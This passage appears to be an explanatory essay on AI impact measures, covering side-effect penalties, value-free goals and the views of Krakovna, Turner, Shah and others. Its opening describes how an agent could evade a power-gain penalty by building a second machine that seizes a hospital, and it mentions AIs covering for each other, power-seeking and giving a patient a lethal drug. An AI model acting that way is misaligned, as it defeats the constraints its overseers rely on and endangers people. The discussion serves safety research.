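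The agent can also get around the penalty by building another agent. Naiff and Goel report Stuart Armstrong's analysis of this problem. Measures based on options are indexical, meaning they refer to what this particular agent can do. Suppose the agent builds a machine that takes control of a hospital and doesn't obey its builder. The builder's abilities may barely change, so a penalty on gaining ability would be very small despite the takeover.

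This evasion works only against penalties on gaining ability. A measure that penalises losses still penalises the agent when a second machine uses up its resources. But a measure that counts only losses, such as relative reachability, permits the cure but also leaves the agent free to gain power. Counting gains restrains the agent, though a second machine can bypass that restraint. Adding the second machine's options to the agent's would require the designer to decide which machines to count together, as with two AIs that cover for each other.

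Naiff and Goel mention two conditions. The agent must not control the second machine once that machine starts to act, and building it must not incur a large penalty. They consider these conditions too loose to prevent the problem.

### Whether the goals can be free of values

Krakovna worried most about how the goals in these measures are chosen. If a designer picks goals at random from all possible goals, most will reward particular arrangements of air molecules. An agent might then protect its ability to stir the air in a room more carefully than it protects a vase. The SafeLife agent avoided this because its goal came from a compressed picture of what it saw. The cruder goal, based on random pixel weights, reduced side effects only slightly in three of the four tasks. "Random" goals therefore seem to work when they are based on features that have already been selected.

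Chaos is less of a problem when impact is measured by changes in the available options than by changes in the exact state of the world. An agent can't return every molecule to its place, but it can preserve the possibility of having vases in the room. For this reason, Krakovna expected a good set of goals to deal with chaotic effects.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that any measure can have three properties at once: independence from human values, protection against every catastrophe, and enough freedom for the AI to do useful work. He thought researchers had concentrated on the first two and would have to sacrifice the third to get them. The four-state model of the cancer case shows how this can happen. Without information about which states people want, the measure gives the cure and the killing the same penalty, so a weight high enough to prevent the killing also prevents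 the cure.

As with the widow's bucket, Krakovna was willing to give up independence from values, as long as the measure is easier to build than a full account of what people want. One way to build such a measure is to choose goals that cover a broad sample of things people care about and let the agent generalise. Another is to have the agent learn from how people have left their surroundings. It can infer from an unbroken vase in a busy room, without asking anyone, that people have probably been walking around it. This seems promising for vases, but a cancer ward contains little evidence about how its patients would weigh a longer life against a damaged heart.

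Koen Holtman, another commenter on Krakovna's post, asked how a measure of lost options could decide between driving over one person, several pigeons or several cats. Krakovna had argued that killing a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon, which explains the easy comparison between a person and pigeons. Turner agreed that the agent needs to know what people value to choose between pigeons and cats.

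His main answer was that impact measures have two aims, and avoiding such side effects is the less important one. The other is to stop a very capable AI from seizing power, and he thought nothing would prevent side effects if that failed. Since power helps with almost any goal, a measure might detect gains in power without information about people's goals. This makes the distant vase and the cats irrelevant, though not the second machine. A critic replied that an AI restricted only in this way would be unsafe for ordinary work, because it could still do any amount of harm short of catastrophe. For example, it could give the patient the lethal drug, since her death would not make it more powerful.
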